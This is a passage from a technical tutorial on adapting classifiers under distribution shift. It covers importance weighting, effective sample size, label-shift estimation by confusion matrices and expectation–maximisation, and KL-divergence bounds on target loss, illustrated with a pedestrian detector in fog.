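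The first term on the right does not depend on ŵ. KLIEP therefore maximises the average of log ŵ over the target inputs, while requiring ŵ to average 1 over the source inputs. Without that requirement, making ŵ larger everywhere would always increase the objective. The maximum value also estimates KL[target|source].

**Least-squares** estimation minimises the squared difference between ŵ and w, averaged over the source. Expanding the square produces a term with the unknown w, the source average of ŵ(x)w(x), but by the weighting identity this equals the target average of ŵ(x). Up to a constant and a factor of two, the objective becomes

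½ · average of ŵ(x)² over p_S − average of ŵ(x) over p_T

Both averages are easy to estimate from unlabelled inputs.

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, show how errors in the weights bias the estimated target loss. If no loss exceeds C, this bias is at most C times the source average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)|. More labelled source data cannot remove it if the weights stay wrong. The estimate also has a sampling error, which depends on how much the weighted losses vary and remains even when the weights are exact.

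### How unequal weights use up data

The effective sample size measures roughly how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size n_eff is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. When n is large, n_eff is close to n divided by the source average of w², because w averages 1 over the source.

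Suppose that the source is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is the same Gaussian with its mean moved to μ. Dividing the densities gives w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2). The source average of exp(2μx) is exp(2μ²), so the average of w² is exp(2μ² − μ²) = exp(μ²), and

n_eff ≈ n · exp(−μ²)

The effective sample size is 37% of the data at μ = 1 and under 2% at μ = 2. The fractions for independent dimensions multiply, so a shift of 1 in each of ten dimensions leaves a fraction exp(−10), and a million examples have an effective sample size of about 45. The KL divergence here is μ²/2 per dimension, so the fraction equals exp(−2·KL[target|source]).

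Together, the ten shifts put the centre of the target √10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations from the centre of the source. Half of the target lies beyond that point, but only about 780 of the million source examples do, and even among these the weights vary widely. In a sample of only 1,000 source examples, fewer than one on average lies that far out. If none does, the largest weights are missing from the calculation and the effective sample size is overestimated.

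### Trading variance for bias

Clipping lowers every weight above a chosen limit to that limit. For the one-dimensional Gaussians at μ = 2, a limit of 10 raises the effective sample size from under 2% of the data to 15%. But 44% of the target distribution lies where weights are clipped, and the average weight falls from 1 to 0.72. Training therefore puts too little weight on the inputs most characteristic of the target.

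Much of the theory of importance weighting assumes either that w has an upper limit or that it is known exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, drop both assumptions. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the two domains:

r(x) = p_T(x) / ((1 − α) p_S(x) + α p_T(x))

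With α = ½, r never exceeds 2, however large w becomes. Solving for w gives w = (1 − α)r/(1 − αr). This conversion magnifies errors when r is near 2, since r = 1.9 corresponds to w = 19 and r = 1.99 to w = 199. Liu and colleagues therefore truncate r before converting it, and raise the truncation limit as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

They prove that regression with these weights can learn almost as fast as any method could, if the ratio has finite moments and there are enough unlabelled inputs. For the least smooth relative ratios their theory covers, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow with the square of the number of labelled ones. They acknowledge that the truncation, the conversion and the smoothing in the kernel estimate all introduce bias, and leave removing it to future work.

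Another remedy raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, w^λ is proportional to the exact weight for a target centred at λμ, and the effective sample size becomes n · exp(−λ²μ²). With λ = ½ and μ = 2, the effective sample size is 37% of n, but the model is fitted to a population halfway between source and target. This biases a misspecified model, and more data does not remove the bias. The bias does not arise if the model is correctly specified, because the same parameters are then best for every population.

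The best exponent depends on how misspecified the model is, which is usually unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a linear regression for each of a range of exponents, from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting), and average the fits. They choose the mixture that minimizes the difference between its predictions on target inputs and those of the fully weighted fit, plus a penalty related to variance. When the model is misspecified, the error of the chosen mixture approaches that of the best possible mixture as the sample grows. When the model is correct, the mixture concentrates on exponents near zero if the penalty grows with the sample size. These results assume that w has an upper limit, which excludes even the Gaussian example.

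Weights can also be computed in a learned space with fewer dimensions. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train an encoder on source labels, use a domain classifier to estimate the density ratio of the features z, and then fit a weighted predictor. The exact weight at z is the average of w(x) over all source inputs that the encoder maps to z. This averaging removes variation in the weights that is unrelated to the label. If only one of the ten shifted dimensions affected y, an encoder that kept only that dimension would raise the effective sample size from 45 to about 368,000.

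The gain depends on z retaining all the information in x about the label, the same condition under which a reduced input preserves covariate shift. If z loses some of that information, Jiao and colleagues' error bound contains an extra term for the mismatch in p(y|z) between the domains, and using more data in the later steps does not remove it.

The experiments give the theory mixed support. On Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources, the method reached 68.9% accuracy with weights computed from features, 67.2% with weights computed from the original images, and 66.7% with no weights. Accuracy was 37.0% without a learned representation, so most of the improvement came from the features. When the networks started from features pretrained on a large image collection, source-only training beat the full method by 10 to 17 percentage points on three of the four targets. The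 experiments are an imperfect test of the theory because they use exponents below one and Office-Caltech may not satisfy covariate shift.

### Why weights fade in deep networks

Even well-estimated weights may have little effect on a deep network after long training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, weighting the two classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, that share had no clear relationship to the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the models trained with different class weights agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values.

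Weighting the training examples changes how a model trades off errors on some examples against errors on others, but a network that classifies every training example correctly has no such trade-offs to make. Training continues to reduce the loss by increasing the margin m, the amount by which the score favours the correct label. For large margins, the cross-entropy loss is close to exp(−m). A weight of 256 changes this to 256 · exp(−m) ≈ exp(−(m − 5.5)), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 5.5. This difference stays fixed as the margins grow, so the weight has less and less effect.

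Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) show mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that a linear classifier's boundary approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples of both classes, whatever the weights. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain that this happens because giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and duplicates do not move that boundary.

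Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores part of the weights' effect. This fits the explanation, since the penalty keeps the margins from growing without limit. Batch normalisation also restores some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on a regularisation setting that has nothing to do with the shift. Stopping early also preserves some of the effect, but makes it depend on how long the model trains. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect generalisation when training is finite, through the margin and the balance between source and target.

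Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of importance weights to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. A weight of 256 then gives 256/m = 1/(m/256), which is the same as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin grows. In their experiments, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. However, their theory for the 1/m tail uses roughly the cube of the ordinary importance weights, so the weighted loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the target loss.

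Both sets of experiments use class or subgroup weights instead of an estimated w(x), but the argument about margins applies to any fixed positive weights. It applies less to a network that cannot fit all its training labels, as may happen with street images that have many ambiguous pixels. A flexible network may also have less need for weights, because it can come closer to a correctly specified model.

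### Clear and foggy images

Fog causes a more basic problem, because clear and foggy images barely overlap as arrays of pixels. If the source contains only clear images, an image of dense fog has infinite weight. Feng and Tian describe infinite ratios as "not fixable in general". A model can't learn what a pedestrian looks like in fog from clear images, whatever their weights.

Suppose that 30% of the target images show dense fog, the rest are clear, and the source has no foggy images. The true ratio then averages 0.7 over the source instead of 1, and the weighted loss covers only the clear 70% of the target. An average below 1 would be a useful warning, but KLIEP and kernel mean matching force the average of their estimated weights to be 1 or close to it, so it can't reveal that the source lacks foggy images.

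If all the target images are foggy, a domain classifier can separate them from the source images almost perfectly, so c(x) is close to zero for every source image. The weights then depend on tiny differences between these probabilities. A slightly overexposed clear image with c = 0.0001 would count about 100 times as much as one with c = 0.000001, although neither contains any fog.

Small shifts add up across many pixels, so even a slight change in brightness can make the weights useless. If a million pixels varied independently and each shifted by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the effective sample size would be n · exp(−100), far below one for any real dataset. This figure does not apply directly to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

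Weighting is still useful for conditions that the source data covers. If the training set includes some lightly hazy images, for example, larger weights can increase their influence on training. An encoder that maps clear and foggy images to overlapping features z could also make the density ratio finite, but weighting by that ratio would be correct only if p(y|z) were the same in both domains.

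## Estimating and correcting a change in class proportions

Reweighting for covariate shift needs a density ratio for every possible image. Label shift is easier to correct, because the ratio of target to source probability is the same for every image of a given class:

w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y)

With k classes, there are only k − 1 numbers to estimate, because the target proportions sum to one. On the suburban road, where the share of pedestrians falls from 20% to 5%, the weights are 0.25 for regions with a pedestrian and 1.19 for the others, and the effective sample size is still 88% of the data. Overlap is also easier to check, because if every class in the target occurs in the source, the source covers every input the target can produce.

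The target data has no labels, so we can't count the classes directly. But if label shift holds for the inputs, it also holds for any function of them, including a classifier's output on an image. The classifier therefore confuses the classes at the same rates in both domains. We can combine these rates with its outputs on unlabelled target images to estimate the target class proportions, however many pixels the images have.

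### Counting predictions and allowing for errors

The simplest estimate is to count how often the classifier predicts each class, but its errors bias the count. Take the pedestrian cue itself as the prediction. It fires for 90% of regions with a pedestrian and 10% of those without, so if a share p of target regions contains a pedestrian, it flags a share

q = 0.90p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.80p

On the suburban road, the cue flags 14% of regions, nearly three times the true share of pedestrians. Solving the equation for p removes the bias and gives p = (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.05.

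Epidemiologists were using this kind of correction for imperfect screening tests in the 1960s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it for modern classifiers and proved bounds on its error. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the labelled source data in two and train a classifier on one half.
2. Run the classifier on the other half to fill in the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of examples that it assigns to class i and that belong to class j.
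3. Run the classifier on the target inputs and record the share μ_i that it assigns to each class i.
4. Solve the linear equations Cw = μ for the weights w, and replace any negative weight with zero.
5. Retrain the classifier, multiplying the loss on each source example by the weight of its class.

For the cue, the equations are 0.18w₁ + 0.08w₀ = 0.14 and 0.02w₁ + 0.72w₀ = 0.86, where w₁ is the weight for pedestrians. The solution is w₁ = 0.25 and w₀ ≈ 1.19, as above.

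The equations have a unique solution only if C is invertible. With two classes, the classifier must flag the two at different rates. If the cue fired for 40% of regions whether or not they contained a pedestrian, q would be 0.40 for every p. With more classes, no class's pattern of predictions can be a weighted combination of the others' patterns. The classifier does not have to be accurate or give reliable probabilities. An engineer can check invertibility before deployment, because C comes entirely from labelled source data.

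A matrix that is only just invertible gives poor estimates. With 1,000 independent target regions, the flagged share of 14% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.80 gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the estimate of p. If the cue fired for 50% of regions with a pedestrian and 40% of those without, the divisor would be 0.10 and the standard error would be about 16 points, three times p.

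For k classes, Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the weights by a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of labelled source examples, m is the number of target inputs, and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which measures how close C is to being non-invertible. Even for a perfect classifier, σ only equals the proportion of the rarest source class. They therefore recommend training on equal numbers of examples from each class when the target proportions are unknown.

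A classifier may never predict a rare class, which leaves a row of zeros in C. Averaging its probabilities instead of counting its top predictions often makes C invertible. Another option is to merge the classes the classifier cannot separate and estimate only their combined share. A variant called regularised learning under label shift (RLLS) adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to 1, which limits the effect of noise.

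### Correcting the outputs

Class weights, like other importance weights, fade when a deep network trains for long. Correcting the outputs with the label-shift formula avoids this problem. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) equals p(y)p(x|y)/p(x) in each domain. Dividing the target version by the source version cancels p(x|y), and the ratio of the two p(x) terms is the same for all classes, so rescaling removes it:

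p_T(y|x) = w(y) p_S(y|x) / Σ_j w(j) p_S(j|x)

If the source probabilities and the weights are exact, so are the corrected probabilities.

Correct probabilities can still lead to bad decisions. On the suburban road, the correction lowers the probability of a pedestrian from 0.69 to 0.32 when the cue fires. A detector that always picks the more likely label will then never report a pedestrian. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but its recall, the share of pedestrians it finds, falls from 90% to zero. The decision should therefore account for how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing a pedestrian is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should report one whenever the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so it will still report one when the cue fires.

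Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, corrected the outputs of image classifiers for changes in class proportions. After an extreme change, the correction raised accuracy slightly but significantly lowered recall averaged over the classes. After milder changes, it made no significant difference to accuracy. They conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers to new proportions do not reliably improve them.

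### Expectation–maximisation

The correction formula needs the target proportions, and good corrected probabilities would reveal those proportions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), resolve this circularity with expectation–maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for fitting models with unobserved variables. It starts from the source proportions and repeats two steps:

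- Correct the classifier's probabilities for every target input, using the current estimate of the proportions.
- Average the corrected probabilities over the target inputs, and take the result as the new estimate.

For the cue on the suburban road, the estimated share of pedestrians starts at 20% and falls to 12.0%, 9.0%, 7.5% and 6.7% in the first four rounds. It converges to 5%, the same estimate the confusion matrix gives.

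Each round increases the likelihood of the target inputs, which up to a constant is

Σ_i log Σ_y w(y) p_S(y|x_i)

Saerens and colleagues warned that the algorithm might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) that the likelihood is concave, so any maximum the algorithm reaches is global.

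Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained on equal numbers from two classes, then tested on data in which one class made up 20% of the test set. The table shows the estimated share of that class and the accuracy before and after correcting the outputs with the EM estimate, all in per cent.

| Dataset | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true proportions |
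|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

EM came closer on two of the three. The comparison may understate how well the confusion matrix method works, because Saerens and colleagues computed the matrix on the training set, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new data. An error rate that is too low makes the correction too small.

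### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM treats the classifier's outputs as true source probabilities. Suppose an overconfident network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 when the cue fires and 0.01 when it does not, instead of the correct 0.69 and 0.027. With 14% of regions flagged, EM converges to 12% pedestrians instead of 5%. The confusion-matrix method still returns 5%, because it uses the classifier's measured error rates rather than its output probabilities.

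The remedy is calibration, which adjusts the classifier's outputs on held-out source data until they match observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier gives each of a large group of source examples a 70% chance of containing a pedestrian, about 70% of them do. The simplest technique, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number T before the softmax. Alexandari and colleagues' bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds an offset b_i for each class, so that the probability of class i is proportional to exp(z_i/T + b_i), where z_i is the class's score. The offsets matter because EM uses each class's average probability, which temperature scaling alone can leave too high or too low.

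In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, calibration improved the EM weights most when the shift was large. For a large shift, they drew the target proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions, with α = 0.1, which usually lets a few classes dominate. With 2,000 held-out source images and 2,000 target images, the median squared error of the EM weights was 0.0105 without calibration, 0.0094 with temperature scaling and 0.00037 with the offsets added. The confusion-matrix method, using averaged probabilities, had an error of about 0.003 regardless of calibration. When the shift was mild (α = 10), calibration reduced the EM error only from 0.0019 to 0.0016.

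Calibration also improved the corrected predictions. On retinal photographs, where healthy eyes made up 73% of the source and 50% of the target, correcting the outputs raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points without calibration and 3.8 points with the offsets. Alexandari and colleagues also recommend using the classifier's average calibrated probabilities on held-out source data as the source proportions in EM. Otherwise, any bias left in the outputs would look like a shift even if the domains were identical.

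Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that the two methods are closely related. Both reduce an input x to some summary z and look for weights that make the reweighted source match the target:

Σ_y p_S(z, y) w(y) = p_T(z) for every z

In the confusion-matrix method, z is the predicted class, and matching means solving a set of linear equations. In EM with a calibrated classifier, z is the full list of predicted probabilities, and matching means minimising the KL divergence from the target to the reweighted source. EM's estimate provably converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from averaged probabilities, is invertible. The confusion-matrix method also needs invertibility, but not calibration.

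Their error bound for EM has two terms. One comes from having only m target inputs and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The other is proportional to the calibration error and does not shrink with more target data.

EM's advantage comes from the finer summary. A confusion matrix counts a region with a 51% chance of a pedestrian and one with a 99% chance as the same prediction, which discards information about the proportions. Garg and colleagues tested this explanation by running EM with probabilities taken from the confusion matrix, and its error was about the same as the confusion-matrix method's. With the full calibrated probabilities, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The binary cue has only two values, so it has no finer summary, and the two methods give exactly the same estimate.

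### Newer estimators

LEIP, a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, starts by counting the classes among the most confident predictions. It then takes the remaining images in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction with the proportions counted so far, and adds the resulting label to the count. A final pass corrects all the predictions again. The table gives 1,000 times the mean squared error of the weights on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.1 and 2,500 held-out source images. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset.

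| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

An uncorrected count of predictions had an error of 50.1, so every method removed most of the error. The choice of calibration mattered more than the choice between EM and LEIP, and RLLS was best when the probabilities were uncalibrated or had only temperature scaling. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the errors with bias-corrected scaling and 1,500 held-out images were 0.28 for LEIP, 0.30 for EM and 2.60 for RLLS.

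Zhang and colleagues assume that the classifier is fairly accurate and confident about most inputs. Their method counts each input entirely as its most likely label, so it is unsuitable for ambiguous inputs. On the suburban road, it would estimate that there are no pedestrians, because "pedestrian" is never the more likely label after correction.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) modifies EM for problems with many classes and uneven training data. Its method, FMAPLS, assumes a Dirichlet distribution over the target proportions. In effect, this adds imaginary examples of each class before EM averages the probabilities. An earlier method, MAPLS, adds the same number for every class, while FMAPLS adjusts the numbers as it runs.

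They trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet-LT, a large photograph collection in which some classes are much rarer than others. In the CIFAR-100 training set, the largest class had about ten times as many images as the smallest. In both target sets the ratio was about 50, and the common classes were chosen at random. The table shows the KL divergence between the true and estimated proportions (lower is better) and the percentage accuracy after correction.

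| Method | CIFAR-100 divergence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-LT divergence | ImageNet-LT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.190 | 63.42 | 1.584 | 46.02 |
| Confusion matrix | 0.145 | 63.25 | 0.351 | 50.93 |
| MAPLS | 0.103 | 63.17 | 0.229 | 51.20 |
| FMAPLS | 0.079 | 63.32 | 0.180 | 52.78 |
| Online FMAPLS | 0.108 | 63.13 | 0.224 | 52.22 |

Better estimates of the class proportions do not always produce better predictions. On CIFAR-100, FMAPLS more than halved EM's divergence without improving accuracy. On ImageNet-LT, where EM's estimates were very poor, FMAPLS raised accuracy by almost 7 points.

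### Proportions that drift over time

In online label shift, the class proportions keep changing while inputs arrive one after another. For example, the share of pedestrians near a school rises and falls during the day, so one estimate for the whole day would be wrong most of the time. One can apply the confusion-matrix method to a window of recent inputs, though Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window gives a less noisy but more outdated estimate.

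For example, suppose the share of pedestrians rises steadily from 5% to 15% while the vehicle processes 10,000 regions. An estimate from the last 1,000 regions lags behind the current share by about 0.5 percentage points and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. An estimate from all 10,000 has a standard error of 0.5 points but lags by 5 points. These standard errors assume independent regions, but consecutive video frames often show the same people, so a real window would need to be longer for the same precision.

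Much of the research replaces the fixed window with continual updates. Hu and Barria trace this approach to Wu and colleagues, who in 2021 adjusted the classifier with small gradient steps as data arrived. Bai and colleagues then constructed an unbiased estimate of the current loss from unlabelled inputs. Baby and colleagues reduced the problem to tracking the proportions by regression, and proved that their method has the best possible dynamic regret, which is the extra loss compared with a sequence of models chosen knowing the proportions at each moment.

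The online version of FMAPLS updates its estimate after every image, and the computation per update depends on the number of classes but not on the number of images seen. A parameter c controls the size of the updates, and a larger c makes the estimate more accurate but slower to adapt. The estimates settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet-LT. Hu and Barria kept the target proportions fixed during each of these runs, so the results don't show how well the method tracks changing proportions.

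Correcting the class proportions when they haven't changed can also do harm, because it adds estimation noise. Saerens and colleagues therefore propose a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the old and new proportions fit the target inputs. In their simulations with two equal source classes, the test detected a change in all ten runs for every altered proportion they tried, and in none of the ten runs where the proportions stayed equal. The test assumes that only the proportions can change.

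### How fog misleads the estimate

In the fog example, the cue fires for only half of the pedestrians, who still fill 20% of regions, and it flags 18% of all regions. The confusion-matrix method, which still assumes a detection rate of 90%, returns

p = (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.10

The estimate is half the true share, and EM converges to the same wrong value. Nothing in the calculation reveals the error, since 10% is a plausible share of pedestrians. More target images would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, and with enough of them a likelihood-ratio test would show a statistically significant change even though the proportions had not changed. In thicker fog, with a detection rate of 30%, the cue would flag 14% of regions, the same as on the clear suburban road, and the method would report 5% pedestrians when the true share was 20%.

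Correcting the outputs with the wrong estimate makes the detector worse. When the cue does not fire, the correction lowers the predicted probability of a pedestrian from 2.7% to 1.2%, while the true probability in fog is 12%. When the cue fires, the correction brings the prediction closer to the true 56%, from 69% to 50%. But the average cross-entropy loss still rises from 0.51 to 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the true probabilities. Because the correction attributes the missing outlines to fewer pedestrians, it makes the vehicle less cautious when pedestrians are harder to see.

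A class that is absent from the source causes a similar error. Suppose the suburban road also has delivery robots in 5% of regions, and their upright shape always triggers the cue. The flagged share rises to 18.5%, and the method estimates 10.6% pedestrians instead of the true 5%. Researchers call this setting open-set label shift. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) proposes an estimator that also gives confidence intervals for the proportions. In simulations, its estimates approached the true values, while the earlier method PULSE was systematically biased.

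A richer output can sometimes expose the problem. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated class weights and comparing their features with those of the target. Under label shift, the two sets should differ only by sampling error. If neither weight is negative, the binary cue always passes this check, because two weights can reproduce its two frequencies exactly. If the detector also recorded the contrast of each region, probably no class weights would reproduce the faded contrasts of a foggy scene. Passing the check still does not prove label shift, because a change in appearance can have the same effect on any given set of features as a change in class proportions.

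For fog, the class proportions and the appearance of the classes need correcting together. The RLSbench benchmark therefore tests label correction combined with methods that adapt the model to the target images.

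## The bound on target loss: source loss plus KL divergence

Importance weights and label-shift corrections each depend on one part of the distribution staying the same, and fog can change every part at once. A bound on the target loss does not depend on knowing which part changed. It limits how far the loss can rise, given the distance between the two joint distributions. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, prove such a bound for the features z that an encoder produces:

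L_T ≤ L_S + (M/√2) · √KL[p_T(z, y)|p_S(z, y)]

The loss on one example is −log p̂(y|z), where p̂(y|z) is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label y. This loss is at most M.

### The proof

Both losses are averages of the same quantity over different distributions of pairs (z, y), so their difference is

L_T − L_S = Σ [p_T(z, y) − p_S(z, y)] · (−log p̂(y|z))

(Nguyen and colleagues' encoder adds random noise to the features. The target loss is then at most this average, by Jensen's inequality, and the rest of the proof is the same.)

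The loss is never negative, so pairs that are rarer in the target than in the source contribute zero or less to the sum. Dropping them can only increase it. On the remaining pairs, no loss exceeds M, which gives

L_T − L_S ≤ M · Σ [p_T(z, y) − p_S(z, y)], summed over pairs that are more common in the target

This last sum is the total variation, TV, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Pinsker's inequality, which holds for any two distributions, limits it by the KL divergence:

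TV ≤ √(KL[p_T|p_S]/2)

Multiplying by M gives the bound.

In the pedestrian example, z is the cue. In 8% of all regions, fog removes the cue from a pedestrian, so TV is 0.08. For M = 3, the classifier must give every label a probability of at least exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues ensure this by shrinking all the class probabilities by the same factor and adding 0.05 to each. A detector trained on the source then has a loss of 0.40 on a pedestrian with a cue and 2.60 on one without. Fog therefore raises the average loss by 0.08 × (2.60 − 0.40) = 0.18, from 0.27 to 0.44.

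The proof overestimates this increase at every step. Dropping the negative term gives 0.21, and replacing 2.60 with M gives 0.24. The KL divergence is 0.102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so Pinsker's inequality raises the figure to 0.68, which accounts for most of the overestimate. Pedestrians without a cue are five times as common in fog as in the source, and such ratios add a lot to the KL divergence even when little probability has moved.

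A smaller M tightens the bound but restricts the classifier more. With M = 3, every class must get a probability of at least 0.05. For the 19 classes of Cityscapes, these minimums add up to 0.95, so no class can get more than about 0.10. With M = 7, the minimum is only 0.0009, but a divergence of 0.102 then adds 1.6 to the bound instead of 0.68.

### The part that unlabelled data can show

As with inputs, the chain rule splits the joint divergence for features into a marginal part, KL[p_T(z)|p_S(z)], and a conditional part, the average of KL[p_T(y|z)|p_S(y|z)] over p_T(z).

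In fog, the marginal part is 0.018 and the conditional part, which depends on target labels, is 0.084. An engineer who ignored the conditional part would calculate a maximum increase in loss of 0.28. The true increase of 0.18 is below that figure, but a calculation that omits the conditional part isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound.

Suppose instead that rain hides half of the pedestrians' outlines, as fog did, and that reflections on the wet road double the rate of false alarms from 10% to 20%. The cue then fires in 0.10 + 0.16 = 26% of regions, as in the source, so the marginal part of the KL divergence is zero. The detector's loss still almost doubles, from 0.27 to 0.53.

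The conditional part of the KL divergence cannot be estimated by using the model's own predictions in place of the missing target labels. A classifier that has learned p_S(y|z) perfectly also outputs p_S(y|z) on target images, so the estimate is always zero. Wang and Mao (2022) point out in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that the true value can be infinite if the classifier gives zero probability to a label that occurs.

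The chain rule can also be applied in the other order, which splits the divergence into a term for the class proportions p(y) and a term for the features within each class, p(z|y). In fog, the change in appearance contributes all 0.102 nats. Under the label shift in the first section's table, the proportions contribute all 0.037 nats. In *Beyond H-Divergence*, Shui, Chen and colleagues (2020) derive both splits for a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They prefer to match features within each class because there are only a few classes to condition on, whereas z is continuous and the same value rarely occurs twice. Matching within classes still requires target labels or good predictions of them.

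### Where the bound becomes uninformative

At a divergence of 2 nats, the added term is (M/√2) · √2 = M. The target loss can't exceed M in any case, so at 2 nats or more the bound gives no information, whatever M is. In practice, the bound becomes uninformative at a slightly smaller divergence, because the source loss is added to this term. With M = 3 and a source loss of 0.27, this happens at 1.66 nats.

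The divergence easily reaches 2 nats in networks with many features. If 256 features are independent Gaussians and the mean of each shifts by an eighth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 256 × (1/8)²/2 = 2 nats. The divergence is infinite for whole images of dense fog because the source never produces them.

Wang and Mao extend the bound and tighten it. They replace the cross-entropy loss with any loss that is R-sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that its extreme values are no more likely than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R:

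|L_T − L_S| ≤ √(2R² · KL[p_T|p_S])

A loss between 0 and M satisfies this with R = M/2, which gives Nguyen and colleagues' formula again. Because the bound is on the absolute difference, it also limits how far the target loss can fall below the source loss. Wang and Mao also show that, for bounded losses, the bound holds with whichever direction of the KL divergence is smaller. In the fog example, KL[source|target] is 0.074, and using it reduces the maximum increase in loss from 0.68 to 0.58.

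Replacing Pinsker's inequality with TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)) gives a tighter bound when the KL divergence is above about 1.6 nats. The added term then stays below M for any finite divergence, but it is still 0.93M at 2 nats and 0.997M at 5, so the improvement matters only when the source loss is very small.

These bounds start from the expected source loss, not the loss on the training set, which is usually lower. Wang and Mao therefore derive a second set of bounds with an extra term that measures how much the trained weights depend on individual source examples. This term motivates a penalty on gradient size during training.

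### How an encoder changes the two parts

If the same encoder processes both domains, it can never raise the joint divergence. The encoder adds no difference of its own, because p(z|x) is the same in both, so the divergence over (x, y, z) equals the divergence over (x, y). By the chain rule, it also equals the divergence over (z, y) plus an average of KL[p_T(x|z, y)|p_S(x|z, y)], which cannot be negative. Hence

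KL[p_T(z, y)|p_S(z, y)] ≤ KL[p_T(x, y)|p_S(x, y)]

This inequality limits the total but not how it divides. An encoder could shrink the marginal part while the conditional part grows, and nobody would see the growth without target labels. Nguyen and colleagues' second proposition gives conditions that limit it:

average over p_T(z) of KL[p_T(y|z)|p_S(y|z)] ≤ average over p_T(x) of KL[p_T(y|x)|p_S(y|x)]

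The main condition is sufficiency, which means that in the source, z must contain as much information about the label as x does. Noisy encoders must also meet a technical condition, that averaging p_S(y|z) over the noise gives p_S(y|x). The other condition is that the ratio p_T(x, y)/p_S(x, y) has a finite upper bound.

The conditional part for z is the target average of log p_T(y|z) minus the target average of log p_S(y|z), and the conditional part for x has the same form. Sufficiency makes p_S(y|z) equal to p_S(y|x) wherever the source has data. Because the ratio is finite, every pair that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, so this equality holds on the target too and the second averages are equal. The first average is no larger for z than for x, because processing an input cannot add information about its label. The conditional part is therefore no larger for z than for x.

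The right-hand side of the proposition depends only on the data, not on the encoder. If the conditions hold, training can focus on the source loss and the marginal part, as Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm does. Under covariate shift, the right-hand side is zero, which is consistent with Tasche's result that sufficient features preserve covariate shift.

### Do the conditions hold?

The finite ratio is a strong overlap requirement, and clear and foggy images violate it. Making their features overlap does not make the proposition apply, because the requirement is on the inputs x. The requirement is more plausible when the source already contains some images of each kind, even if they are rare.

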